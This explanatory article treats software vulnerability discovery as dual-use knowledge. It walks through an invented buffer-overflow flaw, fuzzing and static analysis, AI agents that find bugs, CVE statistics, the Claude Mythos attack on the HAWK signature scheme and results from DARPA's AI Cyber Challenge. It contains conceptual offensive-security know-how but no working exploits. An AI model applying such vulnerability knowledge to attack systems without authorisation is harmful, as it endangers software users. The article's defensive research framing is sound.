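# Finding software vulnerabilities as dual-use knowledge

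## What a vulnerability is and how one is found

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another person's messages or taking control of a remote computer. Large programs nearly always contain some. Software companies and volunteers search for these flaws to repair them, while criminals and intelligence services search for them to break into systems. Since 2024, AI systems have done a growing share of the searching.

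Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves a harmful purpose as readily as a useful one. Knowledge of a vulnerability is dual-use because anyone who knows where the flaw is and what triggers it can either fix it or exploit it. This raises the questions of whether anyone can help defenders find flaws without helping attackers just as much, and what a finder should do with the knowledge. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, describes the whole process as a finder repeatedly asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?"

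### One invented flaw

Suppose a small program displays photographs. Each photo file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The programmer expected short captions, so the program reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, with room for 64 characters. To load a caption, the program reads the number and copies that many characters from the file into the buffer, without checking that they fit. If a file contains the number 200 and a caption of that length, the program writes 136 characters past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever else it had stored there.

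The missing comparison is a bug, meaning a mistake in a program. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but this one is also a vulnerability, because photo files come from strangers and the overwritten memory may hold data that determines what the program does next. Specialists call this common flaw an out-of-bounds write. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it fifth, down from second the year before, and links it to 12 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CVE Find's *CWE-787 Detail* describes a real case in which the reference code for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in computers, lacked length checks, so an attacker could write two bytes past the end of a buffer.

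Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the code around it, which can change. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on, acquired a bug in 2003 that became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. The vulnerability remained for sixteen years until an AI model found it and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it. Vulnerabilities can also arise without a coding mistake. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and lists bad configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes.

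Suppose someone now notices the missing comparison. Their finding is the knowledge of where the flaw is, what triggers it and why. To show that the flaw is real, they make a photo file with an overlong caption and open it, which crashes the viewer. That file is a proof of concept (some researchers say "proof of vulnerability"). The author of an exploit chooses the surplus characters so that the program does something for the author, such as running a command, instead of just crashing. The two terms overlap in practice, and CERT/CC uses "exploit" even for software that only demonstrates that a vulnerability exists. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case a line that rejects any caption longer than 64 characters.

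The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, explain what a vulnerability report should contain in the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. A report must include the affected versions, a description of the problem, any special conditions, and a "reproducer", meaning a way to trigger the flaw and confirm that it happened. The developers would also like the suspected file and function and a proposed fix, because someone who has studied the cause for long enough usually has a good idea of how to fix it. They will not treat a problem that nobody can reproduce as a security bug.

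A vulnerability is a zero-day until the people who could fix it know of it, because they have had zero days to act. This term is also used in different ways, which affects how to read statistics. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. Its figure of 90 zero-days for 2025 therefore includes only flaws whose exploitation was discovered, and leaves out every unknown flaw that nobody used.

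### Ways of finding flaws

The oldest method is to read the code. A reviewer usually starts where outside data enters the program, since an attacker has influence there, and follows the data inward. In the photo viewer, the reviewer would see that the program reads a number from the file and uses it as a length, and would look for code that checks the number before it is used. This takes skill and a lot of time. Some vulnerabilities are found without a search. CERT/CC notes that a security-minded user may notice a feature that seems out of place.

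Static analysis uses a program to do part of the reading, examining the code without running it. Such a tool might trace each value that comes from a file and raise a warning if one controls a copying operation without being checked first. It would flag the caption, but it might also flag a harmless copy whose length some distant part of the program had already checked, and a large codebase can produce many such false alarms. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that because of false alarms, human experts still had to sort the candidates, prove the real ones and repair them.

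Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program repeatedly on inputs its programmer did not expect. Barton Miller and colleagues coined "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. A modern fuzzer would typically start with a few valid photo files, alter some bytes, open the result in the viewer, and repeat this millions of times. It needs a rule for deciding when a run has gone wrong, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls the bug oracle. Early fuzzers detected only crashes, so they missed many bugs. A caption of 65 characters, for example, may overwrite something unimportant and leave the viewer running. Testers therefore build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that halt it as soon as it touches memory outside its proper bounds.

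Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much they observe about the program being tested. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals to work out which inputs would lead down which path, which takes a lot of computing time. Most popular modern fuzzers are grey-box. They record, with little overhead, which parts of the code each input reached, then keep the inputs that reached new parts and alter those next. A grey-box fuzzer can gradually produce well-formed files this way, even without a description of the format.

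A fuzzer produces a proof of concept before anyone understands the flaw, whereas a static analyser identifies a suspect location in the code without proving there is a flaw. Tracing a crash back to the flaw can be laborious. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this work, explains that corrupted memory may cause a failure far from the actual mistake, and that a single mistake may cause several different crashes.

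The newest method uses language-model agents, which are AI systems that can read and write text and code, run programs, and act on the results. Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a simple version. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, looks for a possible flaw, runs the program to test whether the flaw is real, adds debugging output where that helps, and repeats. It finishes by reporting either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. Before the search, the researchers have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. They then start separate copies of the model on different files, beginning with the highest-rated. A final copy checks whether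 each reported bug is real and worth attention.

An agent of this kind combines the older methods. It reads code like a reviewer, runs tests like a fuzzer, and can use a sanitizer to determine whether a suspected memory error is real. When Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them proved genuine. Most other flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors because few have such a reliable oracle. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that combines several techniques and credits each confirmed vulnerability to the one that exposed it. Reading the code exposed many vulnerabilities, while fuzzing alone exposed a few fairly shallow ones. With Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model, a further 36 to 41 per cent came from inferring rules that the code should always obey and detecting violations of them. One such rule might be "a caption never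 exceeds its buffer".

Companies outside the AI laboratories also use such agents. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg flaw, on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Google's Big Sleep and the entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, are more elaborate systems with the same purpose.

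### The life of a vulnerability

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004 on whether the search for flaws repays its cost, divides the life of a vulnerability into six phases. Applied to the photo viewer, they are:

- Introduction: the company releases the viewer with the unchecked caption length in it.
- Discovery: someone finds the flaw.
- Private exploitation: the discoverer, perhaps with a few associates, uses it to break into machines.
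- Disclosure: someone publishes a description.
- Public exploitation: attackers at large use it.
- Fix release: the company issues a patch.

The phases can occur in a different order, and some may not occur at all. Rescorla compares two cases. In "white hat" discovery, the finder has no wish to exploit the flaw and tells the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor publishes a warning and a patch together, so private exploitation never happens, and attacks begin only after the warning is out. In "black hat" discovery, the finder attacks first, and knowledge of the flaw spreads within a small circle while the vendor and users remain unaware. This lasts until someone outside the circle learns of the flaw. Rescorla thinks this most likely happens because an attacker has used it on a machine with an observant operator. After that, events proceed much as in the first case. The model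 is deliberately simple. For instance, it treats disclosure as a single event, whereas CERT/CC stresses that even one vulnerability may be disclosed several times, to different audiences and in different detail.

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The delay between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of them. Meanwhile, attackers can work from the published description of the vulnerability. Rescorla reports earlier measurements in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description was available and rose sharply once ready-made tools appeared.

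Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities, according to the security company VulnCheck, cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). That share held steady in 2026 even as the number of published flaws more than doubled.

### CVE numbers

Counts like these rely on a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Each entry has an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-109618, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Its record also contains a short description and references. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, CVE Numbering Authorities are authorized to issue these identifiers, each within its own area of responsibility. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. SecurityWeek reported in *CISA* that there were more than 460 authorities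 in 2025. Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, where scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 and above are "critical".

The CVE list has grown from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000, according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026). Much of that growth is very recent. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 3,009 new records in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen attributes most of the year's surge to searching with AI.

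However, CVE totals are a rough measure. They depend on how the issuing organizations assign numbers. When the Linux project gained the authority to issue CVE numbers in February 2024, it began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the totals without any matching change in the software. Epoch AI's data gives the date each flaw was published, not when it was discovered. Flaws that their discoverers keep secret normally have no public record, so the catalogue contains almost nothing about private exploitation.

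### Who looks for flaws

Vendors search their own products, and Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all fuzz their software as a routine part of development. Volunteers do much of the same work for open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Independent researchers search for vulnerabilities for money as well as out of interest or for reputation. Many companies pay rewards for reports, and some brokers buy findings and pass them to the vendor. Trend Micro says more than 19,000 researchers contribute to its Zero Day Initiative, one of the largest such broker programmes.

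The evidence about people who search for vulnerabilities in order to attack comes from the attacks that investigators detect. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and could name a likely culprit for 42. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* attributes 18 of these to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spyware, largely to governments, and 15 to state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues attribute the other nine to financially motivated criminals. It was the first year in which they attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. More than half of the 90 have no known user, and the most careful attackers are presumably the hardest to catch, so these proportions may not hold for all zero-day attacks. Charrier and colleagues also describe a spying campaign, which they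 link to China, whose targets included technology companies' intellectual property. They suspect that the stolen material included source code, which the spies could search for new vulnerabilities.

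## Why finding a flaw to fix it is the same work as finding it to use it

Vendors, volunteers, criminals and spies can all read code, run fuzzers and direct AI agents. We can see more clearly how much their work overlaps by dividing a search into five steps: choosing a target, suspecting a flaw, triggering it, explaining its cause and judging its severity.

Anyone looking for flaws in the photo viewer with the unchecked captions would probably start with the code that loads photos. They notice that the program takes a caption's length from the file, and suspect that it never checks that length against the 64 characters the buffer can hold. They make a photo with a 200-character caption, open it, and the viewer crashes. They trace the crash to confirm that the missing check caused it, rather than a fault elsewhere, such as in the code that draws the caption on the screen. Last, they assess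 how serious the flaw is, which depends on how photos reach the viewer and whether the overwritten memory controls what the program does next.

The attacker and defender do different work only from this point on. The defender adds the comparison, checks that ordinary photos still open and that the long caption no longer causes a crash, and gets the new version to users. The attacker works out which extra characters would make the viewer run a command, then has to get the photo onto someone's machine without being noticed.

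Attackers, like defenders, have to judge how severe a bug is, and an attacker who gets it wrong can waste weeks on a harmless one. Severity is easy to misjudge. A newer version of the Linux kernel documentation says that most bugs sent to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones, misclassified by people unfamiliar with the kernel's threat model. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, also part of the kernel documentation, lists what the kernel does and does not protect against. For instance, the kernel must let each user of a shared machine get a fair share of the machine's resources.

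Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, though the usual terms hide this. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) follows convention in dividing security work into offensive and defensive stages. It lists vulnerability discovery as a stage of attack, between scanning and exploitation, and root-cause analysis as a stage of defence. But a vendor also has to discover the flaws in its own software, and someone writing an exploit usually has to understand what causes the flaw. The survey, which covers 274 papers, also found that many AI agents built for authorised attack exercises have abilities that a real attacker could use.

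### A strong claim and a weak one

On a strong reading, "the same work" means that attacker and defender share all the work, so anyone who can repair a flaw can already exploit it, and vice versa. On a weaker reading, they share only the five steps of discovery and then do different work.

The photo viewer is enough to sink the strong claim. Adding a comparison takes one line and some testing, whereas choosing characters that redirect a running program requires detailed knowledge of how the program arranges its memory. Researchers have also measured how differently AI systems perform at exploiting and repairing. The weak claim is more plausible, and the case for it has three premises:

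- A patch and an exploit both need the flaw's location, trigger and cause.
- Nothing in a finding records the purpose of the person who made it.
- Defenders ask for proof that resembles an attack.

### What a patch and an exploit both need

Someone writing a patch needs the location to know which code to change, the trigger to test the change, and the cause to remove the flaw itself rather than a symptom. A patch that rejected only captions of exactly 200 characters would block the demonstration file but leave the viewer as vulnerable as before. Someone writing an exploit needs the location and trigger to reach the same code with the same kind of file, and the cause to predict what the surplus characters will overwrite.

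One objection is that building a usable exploit can take much more work than finding the flaw. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, describes several obstacles that defenders create. A sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the machine, may force an attacker to combine several vulnerabilities. Other protections make a given flaw harder or impossible to exploit. If the photo viewer ran in a sandbox, the caption flaw would give an attacker control of only the viewer until they found a way out. Gaynor cautions that developers tend to overestimate how hard such protections are to bypass, and recommends having people try to bypass them.

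Repair can also take longer than discovery. In a comment on Schneier's *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024), Keith Levkoff, who works for a maker of home-theatre equipment, writes that finding a bug is often much cheaper than fixing it, testing the patch and making sure nothing else broke. All this extra work counts against the strong claim but not the weak one. Some of it is itself discovery, since an attacker who needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox must repeat the five steps.

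A more serious difficulty is that people can patch a flaw without triggering it. A reviewer who sees that the comparison is missing can add it in a minute without making a photo file to trigger the flaw, and entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge patched some flaws with no trigger at all. A defender may not even need to know where a flaw is. Ross Anderson suggests in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that if half of a product's security-critical bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of out-of-bounds write, a new compiler might remove them all without its developers having to know where any of them were.

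A complete finding gives both attackers and defenders what they need from discovery. A defender can sometimes fix a flaw without working out how to trigger it, but an attacker can't, because an exploit has to trigger the flaw to use it.

### Two matching notebooks

Suppose two researchers, Marta and Joel, independently spend a week studying the photo viewer. Both write down the name of the function that loads captions, the missing comparison, the 65-character caption that makes a sanitizer halt the program, and the 200-character caption that crashes the ordinary version. Marta then sends her notes to the company that makes the viewer, while Joel sells his to a broker who supplies a spy agency.

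If someone had swapped the notebooks on Thursday night, the company could have fixed the viewer from Joel's notes and the agency could have attacked it from Marta's. Nobody could have told from the pages which notebook was meant for a fix and which for an attack. Joel himself might not have known what his was for, if he decided only after seeing what the broker would pay. Real notebooks would probably differ at the end, where Marta might sketch a patch and Joel might record how reliably the crash occurs on different computers, but those notes belong to the work that comes after discovery.

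The observation is older than software. Anderson's 2020 textbook *Security Engineering* describes a Victorian dispute over whether locksmiths should discuss the weaknesses of locks. A writer at the time pointed out that locksmiths and burglars both knew how to pick locks, and only the customers did not.

Marta may have had permission. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that consent is one of the principles that separate a penetration tester, whom an organisation allows to break into its systems, from a criminal. That difference matters a great deal in law and ethics, but it doesn't change what someone can learn from Marta's notes. A thief who copied an authorised tester's notebook would learn as much from it as the client did. Happe and colleagues make a similar point about AI tools that ask a person to approve each action.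 Approval helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents, but a malicious operator can approve an attack on someone who never consented.

Governments ran into the same problem when they tried to control the tools instead of their use. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its lists. Happe and colleagues report that the controls hindered routine research, including the sharing of vulnerabilities across borders and international programmes that pay for vulnerability reports. After protests from researchers and large vendors between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the rule as first written, and the participating states narrowed it to allow benign security work.

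The two sides also differ in their access to source code. The company's own staff can read the viewer's source, while Joel may have only the finished program, whose machine instructions are much harder to follow. His search therefore takes longer, but if he succeeds, he finds the same flaw. For open-source software the difference disappears. It is shrinking for closed software too, because language models can now turn a finished program back into readable code, according to Happe and colleagues. Anderson reports that in the standard mathematical model of testing, opening the source helps attack and defence equally. Real products can depart from that model, and a study of the OpenBSD operating system suggested that openness had favoured defence there.

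### Proof that looks like an attack

The June 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation listed a reproducer among the things "absolutely necessary" in a security report and called working exploits "extremely helpful". The developers wanted a reproducer because without one they could not tell whether a fix worked. They refused programs supplied only in machine code and asked for something they could read, such as source code or a list of instructions. They also promised not to release an exploit without the reporter's consent unless it was already public. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developers have since rewritten the guide for Linux 7.4, with new rules for first-time reports and for fixes to bugs that AI has found.

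When developers receive many bug reports, it is sensible to reject those that nobody can reproduce. The June guide justified this by calling such problems unexploitable by definition. That claim is too strong, because developers who fail to reproduce a problem may simply have lacked the right hardware or timing.

A reproducer falls far short of an exploit. For the photo viewer, the file that crashes the program would be enough. So under the kernel's requirements, an honest reporter must produce a proof of concept, and anything beyond it is welcome but optional, which fits the weak claim. An exploit does help when the dispute is about severity, because it leaves little room for speculation. Greg KH (2026), in a message to the kernel's mailing list, quotes Willy Tarreau's complaint that AI-assisted reports which nobody has checked by hand often contain speculative claims about impact and waste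 maintainers' time.

Cryptography is a good comparison for judging the value of proving a flaw by attacking it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found on the mathematical designs behind encryption and digital signatures. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten.

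A working attack is often the easiest evidence of a flaw for a defender to get. The HAWK attack can run from start to finish on a small practice version. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's code recovers the key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message with it and checks the signature with the official software. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), says such a result is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it would require the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages. Anthropic estimates that it is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors, and two of the company's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

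Some organisations pay for attacks on their own systems because finding a flaw to fix it is the same work as finding it to exploit it. Anderson considers a review almost useless if the reviewers want the system to pass, compared with the efforts of people seriously trying to break it. NASA hired contractors to look for bugs in its code for crewed space flight and paid them a bonus for each one they found.

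### One flaw against all of them

According to a well-known argument, defenders and attackers cannot be doing the same work, because a defender must find every flaw and an attacker only one. Anderson quantified this argument in 2001, and *Security Engineering* contains a later version with corrected figures.

Suppose a product has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Testers then find about one bug per thousand hours. Ahmed builds tools for Iran's Revolutionary Guard to break into the US Army's network. His team of half a dozen people does 10,000 hours of testing a year and finds 10 bugs. Brian's job at the US National Security Agency is to stop Ahmed. With the full source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied countries, Brian does the equivalent of 100 million hours of testing and finds 100,000 bugs.

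Brian has put in ten thousand times as much effort as Ahmed but has found only a tenth of the bugs, so the chance that he knows any given one of Ahmed's ten is 10 per cent. If the bugs are independent, the chance that he knows all ten is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. To have an even chance of covering those ten, Brian would have to find about 93 per cent of all the bugs in the product, which would take him about 27 years at his current pace. By then Ahmed would have found a couple of hundred more. Anderson adds that the vendor would probably have stopped fixing the bugs Brian reported long before then, because there were so many.

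Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. The earlier paper argues that, if so, the attacker needs a hundred times as much help, which is still far less than the defender needs.

The calculation compares how many bugs each side needs to find. It gives Ahmed and Brian the same rate of one bug per thousand hours, so the weak claim that finding a single bug takes the same work still holds. But they do not necessarily benefit equally from that work, because Ahmed may need only one bug, while each bug Brian finds lets him close only one hole among a million.

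The size of that advantage depends on assumptions that Anderson partly withdraws. Real vulnerabilities are correlated. If 90 per cent of them are stack overflows and compilers start to trap those, the model should perhaps count them all as one vulnerability, although Anderson notes that the industry has worked on that one for years without fully fixing it. Gaynor disputes the more basic idea that one flaw makes a system insecure, and argues that defenders win when breaking in undetected costs more than the attacker would gain. Monitoring can even reverse the saying, because a single mistake by an intruder may alert the defenders. This seems right about break-ins, which often take several steps, but it does little to help a defender who wants to know which flaws Ahmed has.

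### Flaws in software that nobody uses yet

Anderson's example takes for granted that the army is already running the software. HAWK shows what happens to the argument when nobody is.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that no one has altered it. Its designers, among them Leo Ducas of Leiden University, submitted it in June 2023 to the US standards agency NIST, which was looking for signature schemes that could withstand attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round as one of nine candidates. It was still a proposal, and no production system used it.

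The HAWK signature scheme starts from a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and disguises it. Anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could reduce this task to one of at most half the size. They had no such symmetry that worked against HAWK, and presented their work as grounds for confidence in the scheme's revised security assumption. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found one in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can now recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest distance between points in a much smaller lattice. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use,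 that lattice has 257 dimensions.

The estimated work needed to break the practice version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. The estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, so both remain impractical to attack. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, explaining on the Hawk website that simple fixes, such as doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

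The attack on HAWK is a real case of the same work serving both defence and attack. Van Gent and Pulles proved their theorem while testing HAWK's defences, and the theorem became half of the method for breaking it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent believes in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week.

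The finding gave attackers almost nothing, because no one was using HAWK signatures and Anthropic says the attack does not carry over to the other candidates. It was valuable to defenders because it kept a scheme that was weaker than they had believed out of a standard that others might have relied on for decades.

HAWK is an imperfect test because attacking its full-size versions would have been impractical even if millions of people had been using them. Two other cases separate the difficulty of an attack from whether its target was in use. According to Anthropic, an attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, an encryption scheme in an earlier NIST competition. No standard had yet adopted SIKE. Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database library, before the faulty code appeared in an official release. A comment on Schneier's post quotes the team as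 saying that SQLite's users were therefore not affected. A few months later, the same finding could have been quite valuable to an attacker.

A finding's value to an attacker therefore depends on exposed copies, meaning copies of the flawed version that people are using and the attacker can reach. The photo viewer has none until the company releases it. Their number grows as people install the program and falls as they install the patch, while Marta's notebook stays the same. It also matters whose copies are exposed, since one copy on an army's network may interest a spy more than a million on home computers. When there are no exposed copies, only the defender has an immediate use for the finding. Schneier imagines a future in which developers use AI to remove every easily findable flaw before they ship a program, which would leave older software as the vulnerable part.

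One organisation can want the same finding both to fix a flaw and to exploit it when people on both sides of a border use the vulnerable software. Anderson imagines the head of a US intelligence agency in 2001 whose staff have just found a way to break into Windows 2000. The agency could report it to Microsoft and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and run operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. It would get credit for its successful operations, while its superiors would probably never learn of successful foreign operations against American targets. Anderson thinks a small country has an even stronger incentive to choose attack, because it has fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

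## The AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

In 2024 and 2025, two projects showed that software could do most of the work of finding vulnerabilities in widely used programs with little or no human help. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest, DARPA asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws. Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google developed out of a project to measure how well language models could carry out attacks. The contest began with defence and Big Sleep with offence, but both projects produced systems that read code, identify a possible flaw, trigger it and explain its cause.

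DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which programs attacked one another with exploits on a purpose-built operating system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) compare the two contests in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The AI Cyber Challenge dropped the attacks and used real open-source software written in C and Java. Exploits earned no points, but the organisers rewarded a proof of concept, which they called a "proof of vulnerability".

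### How a cyber reasoning system works

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The seven finalists' systems differed in detail but went through roughly the same stages. Suppose one of them received the photo viewer with the unchecked captions.

It would start by building the viewer from source with sanitizers switched on. It would also build a harness, a small program that passes test data to one part of the software, in this case the code that loads photos. The organisers supplied the harnesses in the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects.

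The system would then fuzz the viewer on many processors at once. Five teams had collected sample files before the contest for their fuzzers to start from. When a fuzzer got stuck, a language model could read the code that was blocking it and write a short script to generate better files. For example, if the viewer expected compressed captions, random changes to a photo would mostly produce data the viewer couldn't unpack. A model could identify the compression format from the code and write a script that compresses an overlong caption correctly.

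Meanwhile, in most of the systems, other language-model agents searched the code for suspicious places, using static analysis and lists of functions that programmers often misuse. After discarding the weaker suspicions, an agent tried to write an input that would crash the program at the suspected line. Some teams split this task between two agents, one to reach the line and the other to trigger the flaw. Agents passed even their failed inputs to the fuzzer, because an input that almost triggers a flaw may need only a small random change to succeed.

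When an input crashed the program, the system reran the program on that input to confirm the crash. It also checked whether it had already reported the same flaw, usually by comparing which functions the program was running when it failed. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

To write a patch, a model would receive the crash report and the relevant code. In four of the systems, a separate component first worked out the cause of the crash. The system would apply the proposed change, rebuild the viewer, and check that the overlong caption no longer crashed it. Nearly all the systems also ran the project's own tests to make sure ordinary photos still opened. If a check failed, the model would receive the error message and try again. Two teams also fuzzed the patched program briefly, in case the patch had blocked only one route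 to the flaw.

Only the patching stage is specific to defence, and most of its machinery depends on having the crash first.

### How the organisers scored proofs and patches

The organisers gave up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch, reasoning that a patch solves a developer's problem while a proof only demonstrates it. Systems could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was genuine. They could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, but they lost points for wrong links. Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, and those submitted at the last minute earned half the points.

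Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's score for the whole challenge. The penalty was mild at low error rates, to encourage experiments. A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right half the time lost 6 per cent and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent.

In the semifinal, a system could patch only flaws it had proved itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all seven teams. This helped systems that could repair a flaw without triggering it, and made superficial patches riskier. A patch that blocked only 200-character captions would fail if another team's proof used a 150-character caption.

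### Three designs

Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, built its system Atlantis on the idea that different methods fail in different places. Atlantis ran several independent bug-finding modules that shared their inputs, and had eight patching agents with different designs. Some followed a fixed sequence of steps, some chose what to look up next, and some were existing coding assistants. Atlantis accepted the first valid patch any of them produced.

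Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, relied more on its staff's knowledge of the work. Its system, Buttercup, divided each challenge into well-defined tasks in a fixed order and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. One agent looked for the cause of a flaw, another wrote the patch, and a third studied failures and suggested corrections. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough once it had broken the problem down well.

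Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave the models the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, was organised around a list of suspected bugs, which its agents identified, filtered, and tried to trigger and patch. RoboDuck could submit a patch even for a bug it had failed to trigger. Because that was risky, it first waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its earlier patches had done.

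### The 2025 final

In the final, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand and modelled on old ones, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data. Early reports gave the number of flaws as 70, which DARPA later corrected.

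DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final searched more than 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, entrants found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. The finalists submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. The totals include any flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so a maintainer who ran only one system would probably find and patch fewer.

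DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the systems look somewhat more cost-effective than they were. A company pays a bounty only for a flaw that someone has found, whereas a system could finish a contest task without finding one. The entrants also had ready-made harnesses that directed them to code worth testing.

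The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and the teams supplied patches for 11. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. Each of the seven systems found at least one.

The scores of the top three teams, and of a university team called 42-b3yond-6ug that came sixth, show how much depended on patches:

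| Team | Proofs | Patches | Judging warnings | Linking findings | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |

42-b3yond-6ug scored more for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta. It still finished far behind because a bug in its software kept it from submitting patches properly.

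### What decided the result

Team Atlanta won $4 million, mainly because its system kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth, though both had been competitive until then. Trail of Bits finished second because it was more accurate than Theori, which would have finished ahead of it without losing 16.3 points to penalties. Only 31.7 per cent of Theori's patches were correct, against 79.2 per cent for Trail of Bits and 83.8 per cent for Team Atlanta.

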